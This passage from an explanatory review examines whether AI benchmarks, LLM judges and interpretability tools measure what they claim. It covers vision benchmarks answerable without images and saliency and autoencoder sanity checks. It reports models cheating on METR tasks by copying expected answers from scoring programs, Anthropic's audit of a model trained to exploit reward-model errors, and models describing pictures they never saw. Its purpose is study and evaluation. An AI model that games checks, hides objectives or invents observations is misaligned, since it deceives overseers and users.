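Pangu-Weather would have the better overall average, but ECMWF's forecasts would have been more useful to people on an island that a typhoon unexpectedly turned towards. The rarity of such turns doesn't fully explain the difference, since looping storms are even rarer and Pangu-Weather did best on them. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Pangu-Weather's poor representation of a storm's inner structure. That would fit Bonavita's findings, but Xu and colleagues contradict themselves about which large-scale winds favour which model, and 14 storms are too few to show whether their explanation is right.

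The argument fails when people use a model for something its scores don't measure. Hakim and Masanam suggest using Pangu-Weather to try out scientific ideas quickly before running the most promising ones on a physics-based model. This means predicting how the atmosphere would respond to something that has never happened, so past forecast scores are weak evidence that the model will get this right. Hakim and Masanam's four experiments are better evidence, at least for large disturbances.

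Drug researchers often use a model mainly for something other than what it was tested on. For example, a tumour can become resistant to a drug through a mutation that changes the binding site, and chemists want to know whether the drug still fits. A model that returns the drug's old position would suggest that it does. *Large scale prospective evaluation*, a study of co-folding on new compounds, describes an earlier, more encouraging result from AlphaFold 2. Tests on known complexes had suggested that AlphaFold 2's structures were worse than experimental ones for placing drug molecules. But when researchers searched for new binding molecules using each kind of structure, both led them to about the same number, of similar quality.

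## Do the scores given to and by language models measure what they name?

Vafa and colleagues could compare the forces a network predicted with Newton's law, but no such law gives the right answer for how well a language model reasons or understands pictures. Developers name a benchmark after the ability they hope it measures, and readers tend to assume that the score measures it. Language models also produce scores when they grade other models' answers or sort texts into categories for researchers. Tests on cases with known answers have exposed problems with both kinds of score.

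### Questions about missing pictures

If a tester removes the pictures from a benchmark of visual understanding and keeps the questions, a model's score should fall to about chance. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tried this on six benchmarks in *Mirage*. Three cover general subjects (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and the others cover radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and general medicine (MedXpertQA-MM). The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 without telling the models that the pictures were missing.

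On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. The figure varied from 60% to 99% between benchmarks and tended to be highest for the medical ones. Asadi and colleagues call this ratio the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures.

The ratio is hard to interpret because guessing doesn't give a ratio of zero. VQA-RAD has yes-or-no questions, which a coin toss answers correctly 50% of the time. A model that scores 75% with pictures and tosses a coin without them would have a mirage score of 67%. The accuracies themselves are more informative, and the table gives them for three models. The last column gives accuracy on a smaller "cleaned" set of questions, explained below.

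| Benchmark and model | Without pictures | With pictures | With pictures, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MMMU-Pro: GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
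| MicroVQA: Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |

Random guessing would give 25% on MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, and 20% on the other two, which have five. Without the pictures, every model still scored clearly above chance. The MMMU-Pro results are the most surprising, because its makers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

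Asadi and colleagues also state that in every combination of model and benchmark, the accuracy without pictures was larger than the gain from adding them. The counts in their paper don't fully support this. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without pictures and gained 37 points with them, and on MedXpertQA-MM it also gained slightly more than it had scored without them. The pictures clearly matter to that model, but its 69% on MicroVQA doesn't by itself show how much.

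A model can sometimes answer such questions from text alone, because some come with a patient's history, some have an answer that is much more common than the others, and some may have been in the training data. Telling Gemini 3 Pro which benchmark the questions came from raised its accuracy without pictures, which suggests that it had learned patterns particular to that benchmark.

To find out how well a model could score using text alone, Asadi and colleagues took Qwen 2.5, a small language model that can't process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest public benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On ReXVQA's held-out test, the model beat all the leading image-reading models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The radiologists were at a disadvantage because they hadn't practised on 100,000 similar questions. But the model never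 received an X-ray, so a high score on ReXVQA is not enough to show that a model can read X-rays.

The models' explanations don't reveal the problem either. On 200 questions about missing pictures, the models on average described visual details more than 60% of the time without mentioning that they had no picture. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro answered that there were ninety-eight people in the image. A doctor whose upload had failed could receive a detailed description of a scan that the model never had.

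Benchmark makers often look for flawed questions by telling a model that there is no picture and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it was less accurate than when they didn't mention that the picture was missing. A benchmark maker who relies on explicit guessing will therefore miss some flawed questions.

### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean, which runs each model without pictures, deletes every question that any model answered correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions. On the three benchmarks in the table, it deleted 74% to 77% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM.

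The new order of those two models could easily be due to chance. They are one point apart on the cleaned MMMU-Pro and two points apart on the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM. With 428 and 514 questions left, each score has a 95% range of about ±4 points. The more interesting change is that GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points on the full MMMU-Pro but had no lead on the cleaned version.

The procedure also deletes many sound questions. If three models guessed at random and independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. B-Clean would delete all of these, although none could be answered from the text. The deletions also lower the scores on the remaining questions, because a model that makes the same guess with and without the picture loses exactly the questions it guessed right. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, less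 than random guessing would give.

Asadi and colleagues warn that cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning. They also recommend reporting the difference between scores with and without pictures. This keeps all the questions and is much easier to interpret.

### What 445 benchmarks claim to measure

Removing the pictures is a fair test because visual understanding requires, at a minimum, that the picture affect the answer. Such a test is harder to design for a benchmark of "reasoning" or "harmlessness". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark makers deal with this difficulty. Their 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

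Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. So about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition, 37% had a disputed one and 22% had none. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was named for. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

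The choice of questions can also limit what a score measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on a benchmark built from old AIME papers would therefore not predict how well a model works with large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or gave a range of uncertainty when comparing models. Suppose one model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 76%. If their results are independent, the 95% range for the difference runs from about −4 to 12 points. These results don't establish which model is better, although a table with only the two percentages would suggest that the first one is.

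The review's figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether a definition is contested also requires judgement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and anything newer than 2024.

Bean and colleagues examine one benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. It consists of school mathematics problems, and its makers described it as useful for testing "informal reasoning". Solving one of its problems takes reading comprehension, logic and arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of them. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally a valid measure of performance on school mathematics problems, although models have probably seen some of its questions in training. Readers who use its scores as evidence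 about logical reasoning need a further argument.

### One model with three time horizons

Even a carefully defined score can have several meanings. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports for many models a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. It called none of the three figures robust.

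A model cheats when it gets a task marked as complete without doing the work, for example by copying the expected answer from the scoring program. To see how this affects a time horizon, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a skilled person eight hours. It completes 40 properly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30.

| How the tester counts cheating | Success rate on eight-hour tasks |
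|---|---|
| As failure | 40% |
| By leaving those tasks out | 57% |
| As success | 70% |

The model's time horizon is below eight hours if cheating counts as failure, and above eight hours if cheating counts as success or the tasks it cheated on are left out. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as intended, which is what an employer would want to know. Counting it as success measures how often the model can get a task marked as complete by any means. Leaving the tasks out estimates how often the model would succeed if it never cheated, but only if those tasks were about as hard for it as the rest. A model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't do, which would make this estimate too high.

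METR's highest time horizon for this model was at least 24 times its lowest. Collecting more tasks of the same kind would make each figure more precise but would not remove the differences between them. Anyone who quotes a single figure needs to say how METR counted the cheating.

### Judges that miss overclaiming

When a language model acts as a judge, it should measure an attribute of the text, and a tester can edit that text. Chen and colleagues, whose definitions of invariance and construct sensitivity appear earlier, used such edits to test how well seven judges decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence.

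Suppose a study supports the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis." An edit can make it overclaim by widening the scope, such as changing "adults with arthritis" to "adults", or by strengthening the commitment, such as changing "may reduce" to "reduces". Either edit should change a judge's verdict, but rewriting the sentence in a more formal style should not. The test used 246 edits that people had confirmed as overclaiming and 96 they had confirmed as harmless.

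Each judge graded every sentence, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge to turn its grades into verdicts. They set each cut-off so that the judge's verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits. This allows a fair comparison, because a judge that changes its verdict easily will catch more overclaiming but also raise more false alarms.

| Judge | Invariance | Construct sensitivity | Sensitivity to scope | Sensitivity to strength |
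|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

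On average, the judges changed their verdict after 32% of the edits that made a claim too strong or too broad, and after 5.5% of the harmless ones. They were almost six times as likely to react to the overclaiming edits, but still missed about two-thirds of them. Llama 4 Scout would have ranked joint first if only the harmless edits had been tested, although it missed more than 90% of the overclaiming.

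Most of these judges are small, cheap models, and larger ones may do better. The edits were also deliberately small, so a judge might give a strengthened claim a slightly lower grade without crossing the cut-off, which would count as a miss. The low sensitivity therefore applies to verdicts about single sentences and doesn't show that judges would fail to detect exaggeration throughout a report.

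All seven judges caught scope edits more often than strength edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. Strengthening a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, compared with 21.0% for removing a hedge such as "may". But the judges caught the removal of a condition, which counts as a strength edit, more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. A different grouping that the researchers tried afterwards fitted the results somewhat better. It is therefore safer to say that judges often miss the removal of a hedge than that they are poor at catching strength edits in general.

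This weakness would have been hard to find if a language model had decided which edits counted, because the test would have contained only the strength edits that a model could already recognise. A model did decide in an early version of the study, and it rejected all 12 of the strength edits the researchers checked, each time noting the change but labelling it unimportant.

Some of the preprint's claims go further than its results. It says the judges were tested in four domains but doesn't report results for each one. The abstract says telling a model to be accurate has opposite effects on scope and strength, but the main text says the researchers haven't yet measured this. It would be especially useful if another group repeated the work with stronger judges and a different construct.

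### Predicting human labels without reading for meaning

Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with the labels in a public set of answers. Most of these sets contain pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one. Chen and colleagues tested whether simple programs could predict the labels from surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters.

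| Label set | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The abstract gives the range of 55% to 67% for five public sets, but the range comes from these four, because the fifth rates answers one at a time. A judge that agrees with 70% of the MT-Bench votes does only slightly better than a program that doesn't check whether an answer is true.

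The agreement therefore can't show whether the judge relies on length or punctuation, just as 95% accuracy couldn't distinguish a lung model from a scanner model. The programs may also have picked up a little of the content, since short strings of characters can identify some words. They did much worse when Chen and colleagues trained them on one set and tested them on another, so part of their success came from quirks of each set.

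The MT-Bench result may reflect people voting for longer answers even when those answers are worse, or people finding longer answers more useful. In the second case, length is part of what the votes are supposed to measure, if a judge's score is meant to predict which answer people would prefer. Length would still be a shortcut if the score is meant to show which answer is correct.

RM-Bench was the hardest to predict because it includes every answer in three styles, so a program could learn little from style about which answer was better. Describing each printer fault in both 50 and 400 words works the same way.

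### Right codes for the wrong reasons

Social scientists often turn text into data by coding it, or assigning each passage to a category such as "expresses ambition for a child". Trained people used to do this work, but language models now do much of it. Researchers usually accept a model as a coder if its codes agree with people's codes. Pita (2026), in the preprint *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that this agreement shows the codes are reliable but does not settle whether they are valid.

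Pita describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 categories. In ten categories, the errors depended on who was speaking. For low ambition for a child's education, the errors differed so much between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and of daughters, that they could have reversed the relationship a researcher would report. A conventional model trained on codes assigned by people had biased errors in only one category, so the task itself was possible.

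In the other study, Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT and human raters to judge from transcripts of speed dates whether the two people were attracted to each other. The researchers knew which pairs had exchanged contact details, so they could check the answers. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with the human ones at between 0.21 and 0.35, but each correlated with the real outcome at only about 0.12. Both ChatGPT and the human raters took negative words as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. If the researchers had used the human ratings as the known answers, ChatGPT would have seemed more accurate than it was.

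The wording of the instructions can affect a model's labels as much as the text does. In one set of texts, a model applied the category "authority" (a moral concern for respecting authority) 96% more often than people did. After researchers added worked examples to the instructions, it applied the category 38% less often than people did. The number of texts labeled "authority" therefore can't be interpreted the same way under both sets of instructions.

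Pita's remedy is to break a category into parts and test each one. In moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, a text expresses "care" if it presents a being as suffering, treats the suffering as morally relevant, and takes a stance towards it. A model that only looks for words about harm may still do well on ordinary texts, because such words and care often occur together. Two invented sentences would expose it:

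| Sentence | Contains words about harm | Expresses care |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient had three broken ribs." | Yes | No |
| "Nobody should have to sleep outside in January." | No | Yes |

Pita's method asks the model a yes-or-no question about each part and requires it to quote the words that support each answer. A statistical formula, fitted to human codes, then combines the answers. If the formula gives nearly all the weight to the question about suffering and almost none to the one about the author's stance, the researcher knows that the codes don't follow the theory and can revise the questions.

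Pita leaves demonstrating this method to a later paper. The method may have trouble with cases like the speed dates, because its weights come from human codes and would reflect any mistake that people share with the model. The model could also take a shortcut on each of the smaller questions, and the words it quotes may not be the ones that determined its answer. Sentences like the two above would test the model on the smaller questions without relying on the weights or the quoted words, if the theory is clear enough for people to agree on the right codes.

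### What would establish validity?

Researchers disagree about how to justify a broad label such as "reasoning". One proposal is to combine scores from many benchmarks statistically to estimate the ability behind them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, points out that even if each mathematics benchmark has faults, the errors should partly cancel out across many benchmarks.

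Psychologists have long used such methods to study human abilities, but language models pose an extra problem because larger models do better at almost everything. When researchers apply the methods to benchmark scores, the main "ability" they find is often little more than model size. Similarly, height and vocabulary would go together in a class of mixed ages because both increase with age.

Kearns therefore includes size in the model. In simplified form, the score of model m on benchmark b is

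y = λ_b × c_m + error,

where c_m is the model's ability and λ_b is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. The ability in turn depends on size:

c_m = β × log(size of m) + u_m.

The term u_m is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain, such as the effect of better training data. Kearns fitted a model of this kind to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores. It described the scores better, for its complexity, than the psychologists' approach did. It also predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than a computer science method that condenses a language model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and predicts its performance on other tasks from those numbers instead of its size.

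But predicting scores on another benchmark doesn't establish what the estimated ability is. Errors cancel out only if they are unrelated, and benchmarks often share a flaw. Suppose someone applied this method to the six benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues tested. Models can answer many of the questions in all six from text alone, so the estimated ability would probably be largely skill at using textual clues. It might predict scores very well on a seventh benchmark with the same flaw. A researcher could call it "visual understanding" and nothing in the statistics would contradict the name, but running the models without the pictures would reveal the mistake.

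Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, would start with theory. A nomological network is the web of predicted relations that Cronbach and Meehl used to decide whether their test measured anxiety or ambition. Freiesleben adopted Kane's step-by-step procedure in earlier work with Zezulka, but he now argues that for broad abilities it offers too little help with the first problem, defining a term like "reasoning". He also rejects Borsboom's causal standard for language models, because it requires that the ability exist inside the model and cause the scores, which nobody has shown for an ability as broad as reasoning.

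For reasoning, Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, are at the bottom. Broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are in the middle, and a general factor at the top explains why people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. A benchmark maker would write down these relations first, then design a test for each narrow task and check whether the scores relate to each other as the theory predicts.

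Borsboom objected to the whole approach because few psychological terms have a unique place in such a web. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' webs were sparse because they couldn't give the same people hundreds of tests, while anyone can run one language model on as many benchmarks as they like. He concedes that a theory of human abilities may not fit language models, but prefers to start from one because people who read that a model can "reason" will understand the word in its human sense.

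Kearns's results suggest a problem with this plan. The theory predicts that a model's abilities will be correlated, but they would also be correlated if they all improved with model size. Finding the predicted correlations would be only weak evidence that the benchmarks measure reasoning and memory. A better test would be to look for correlations among models of about the same size, or to check cases where the theory predicts that one ability will change and another will not.

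The dispute matters less for scores that models give to texts. A tester can strengthen a claim in a text and check whether the judge's score changes. This is close to what Borsboom asks for, and it requires no theory of what happens inside the judge. Nobody can adjust a model's reasoning in the same way, but a tester can sometimes find or build a model that certainly lacks the ability in question and run the benchmark on it. The text-only model that came top on a chest X-ray benchmark was a test of this kind. It required no theory of vision beyond the fact that a model can't see an image it isn't given.

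For reasoning, it is unclear what such a model would be. A program that only looks up memorised answers would probably qualify, and if it passed a benchmark, that would cast doubt on whether the benchmark measures reasoning. But people disagree about whether a model that applies a familiar method to a new problem is reasoning, and a tester can't choose known cases until that is settled. Freiesleben's approach is most useful here. Until a theory settles what counts as reasoning, a benchmark maker can avoid much of the problem by choosing a narrower name, such as "school mathematics problems" for GSM8K.

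## How are tools that read a model's internal states checked?

Researchers have built tools that estimate how important each part of an input is, how strong a concept is inside the network, or how likely an answer is to be a lie. Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so testers have no correct values to compare the estimates with. They can instead remove what a tool is supposed to find and see whether the tool's output changes, or plant something and see whether the tool finds it.

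### Explanation maps and random weights

An explanation map, or saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that affected a classifier's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the classifier's score. For a classifier with two inputs and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂).

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so replacing them with random numbers removes what a saliency map should explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this one layer at a time, starting from the output end, and compared each new map with the original. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps stayed the same however much of the network they randomised, so a developer couldn't use them to find a fault in a network.

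These maps had looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any network or training. An outline of a bird seems to explain the answer "bird" even if the network didn't use it.

Some methods gave a more complicated result. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the gradient is, and the digit's shape is always visible. On photographs, a bird remained visible in such maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. But someone comparing the maps by eye could have missed that the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched those in the original maps. With signs included, the rank correlation between the old and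 new maps fell to zero almost immediately.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images, but its Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

The choice of images affects these results. If a picture contains only one object, maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the tester knew which object should matter to each. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different for a random network. So it can respond to what a network has learned, although its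 maps in the 2018 tests did not show this.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at one layer, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept. In symbols,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where x is the list of activations, each d is the direction of one dictionary entry, and each z is that entry's strength. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given x.

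A dictionary can have tens of thousands of entries, so researchers use language models to interpret them. One model reads texts that activate an entry and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the entry. The accuracy of these predictions is the entry's interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the weight randomisation test to this score in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on the original networks and on versions with random weights. The scores for the original and random networks were similar in many settings. Scores were near chance only in a control where each word was represented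 by new random numbers every time it occurred. An earlier study of one-layer networks had found a clear difference between trained and random weights, and Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap in their smaller models than in their larger ones.

A random, untrained network still carries information about which word it has received, and an autoencoder can detect this. One entry from such a network responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about shoes, tennis coaches or medical training equipment. It is easy to predict when such an entry will be active, even though the network has learned nothing about trainers.

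Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different words. If pᵢ is the share of its activity that falls on word i, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

An entry that responds to one word has an entropy (H) of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it tended to stay low. High entropy alone doesn't indicate a concept, because the control that used random numbers for words had high entropy throughout. But only the trained networks had entries with both high entropy and good interpretability scores.

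Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder's entries represent anything the network learned. The autoencoder may still find something real. A random network preserves the difference between words, so an autoencoder that finds a "trainers" entry in such a network is arguably correct.

### Planting a dictionary

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders find the right dictionary entries when those entries are known in advance. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them in varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. The table shows the share of the 3,200 directions that each recovered.

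| How often the planted entries occurred | TopK | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 99.9% | Almost none |
| A few often, most rarely | 43% | 7% to 9% |

BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 directions in the first setting. The three failing types still reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 67% of their variation. In the second setting, all four types accounted for about 71%.

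An autoencoder can reproduce activations without finding the right dictionary entries. Suppose the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an activation is (3, 1), which is three times the first plus one times the second. It is also two times (1, 1) plus one times (1, −1). Both dictionaries reproduce the activation perfectly with two entries, so we can't tell which is right from the quality of the reproduction.

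Nobody knows the right entries for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used null cases there. They randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the network, which Heap and colleagues had randomised. In the main comparison, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a test of how well one entry picks out a concept, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing facts by changing entries.

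The closest matches came from a version that was less random than this suggests. Its directions could move during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). This version could still learn a great deal, because a direction within that limit can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the network used, typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

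Versions with completely fixed random parts did worse on two of the measures. They accounted for about 60% of the variation in the activations, while a normal autoencoder accounted for 85%. On editing, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, while normal autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74. The test of picking out concepts was much less informative. An autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a normal one. Guessing would score 0.50. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures and leave open whether better autoencoders could find the right entries.

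### Algorithms and objectives

Testers can also build a whole algorithm into a network by setting its weights directly. Tracr, which researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. If the program counts how often each word occurs, the tester knows which part of the network holds the count and which parts play no role in it. A tool for locating computations should find the first and ignore the others. Such networks are much tidier than trained ones, so InterpBench (2024) instead uses networks trained to follow a known algorithm.

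In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a language model the objective of exploiting errors in reward models. A reward model is a program that scores answers, and developers often use one to train language models. They taught the language model about supposed errors in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. It then also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. Four teams who didn't know about the objective examined the language model, and three found it.

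This is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much the internal tools helped, because the teams also searched the training data and questioned the model. All four teams examined the same model, so the exercise can't measure the rate of false alarms. That would require giving some teams a model with no planted objective.

### Planted preferences

Another way to read a model's internal state is to ask the model about it. The answers need checking because a model can give a believable account of its decisions that has nothing to do with how it made them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted numerical preferences in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, then asked the models to report those preferences.

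The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two apartments that differed in five respects. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each respect. Suppose there were only two weights, 80 for floor area and −40 for ceiling height. An apartment rated 0.9 for area and 0.8 for height would score 72 − 32 = 40. One rated 0.6 for area and 0.1 for height would score 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth would choose it. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker but never showed the models the weights.

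Planting doesn't always work, so Plunkett and colleagues checked it by having the models make new choices and estimating the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers used the estimated weights as the known answers.

They then asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. Later, they trained the models on examples of correct reports and tested them on other decision-makers. The table gives the correlation between reported and actual weights.

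| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Natural weights | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Natural weights, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is a null case, because the original models had no access to the planted weights. Their near-zero correlations show that common sense was little help in guessing the weights. The other models must have learned something about the weights from the choices they were trained on. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be introspection, because the training might also have taught the models what to report without their examining anything inside themselves.

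### Injected concepts

A tester can also plant a concept while a model is running. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025) developed this test, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The tester takes a list of numbers v that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and adds it to the model's activations h:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Lindsey told the model that someone might inject a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and asked what the thought was about. In control trials he injected nothing.

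*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of the injection trials and gave almost no false alarms. A "yes" from such a model is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is very weak evidence against one. In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, the model would answer "no" about 180 times, and about 80 of those answers (44%) would be wrong.

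Several groups repeated the experiment in 2026 on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into a Qwen model and a Llama model. Both models detected a substantial share of them. Qwen had no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama had none in 50. By the earlier calculation for cases passed without a failure, their false-alarm rates could still be as high as 9.5% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama.

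Injecting a concept might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check this, Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts and asked absurd questions, including whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The rate of "yes" answers to these questions didn't match the detection rate, so a general tendency to agree can't fully explain the result. But the models often noticed an injection and then named the wrong concept, often "apple", so a model can be fairly good at detecting injections even if it is poor at identifying what was injected.

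Detection also depends heavily on the set-up. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that Qwen-32B detected only 0.3% of injections at first but 39.2% after a prompt with information about introspection, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. In another experiment the paper describes, removing the part of the activations associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training raises detection further. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a model to notice injections. It detected up to 95.5% of injected concepts that were left out of the training and named 71.2% correctly, with no false alarms.

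*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions what these successes mean. A model might notice that something irregular has happened to its processing without representing its own state, much as a driver can hear that an engine sounds odd without knowing what is wrong. Training may also create the ability to detect injections rather than reveal one the model already had. Researchers can test the first possibility by comparing injections with equally strange changes to the input text. *Latent Introspection* describes one such experiment in which models couldn't reliably distinguish the two, which supports the explanation that they notice only an irregularity.

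### Are planted structures easier to find?

The main objection to planted cases is that they may be easier to find than natural ones, and it applies strongly to concept injection. The tester adds an unusual amount of one concept at one point, so the model may detect it because it is out of place in a way that a concept arising naturally from a text would not be. Joseph Weber raised a similar objection to artificial pulses when defending his gravitational-wave detector.

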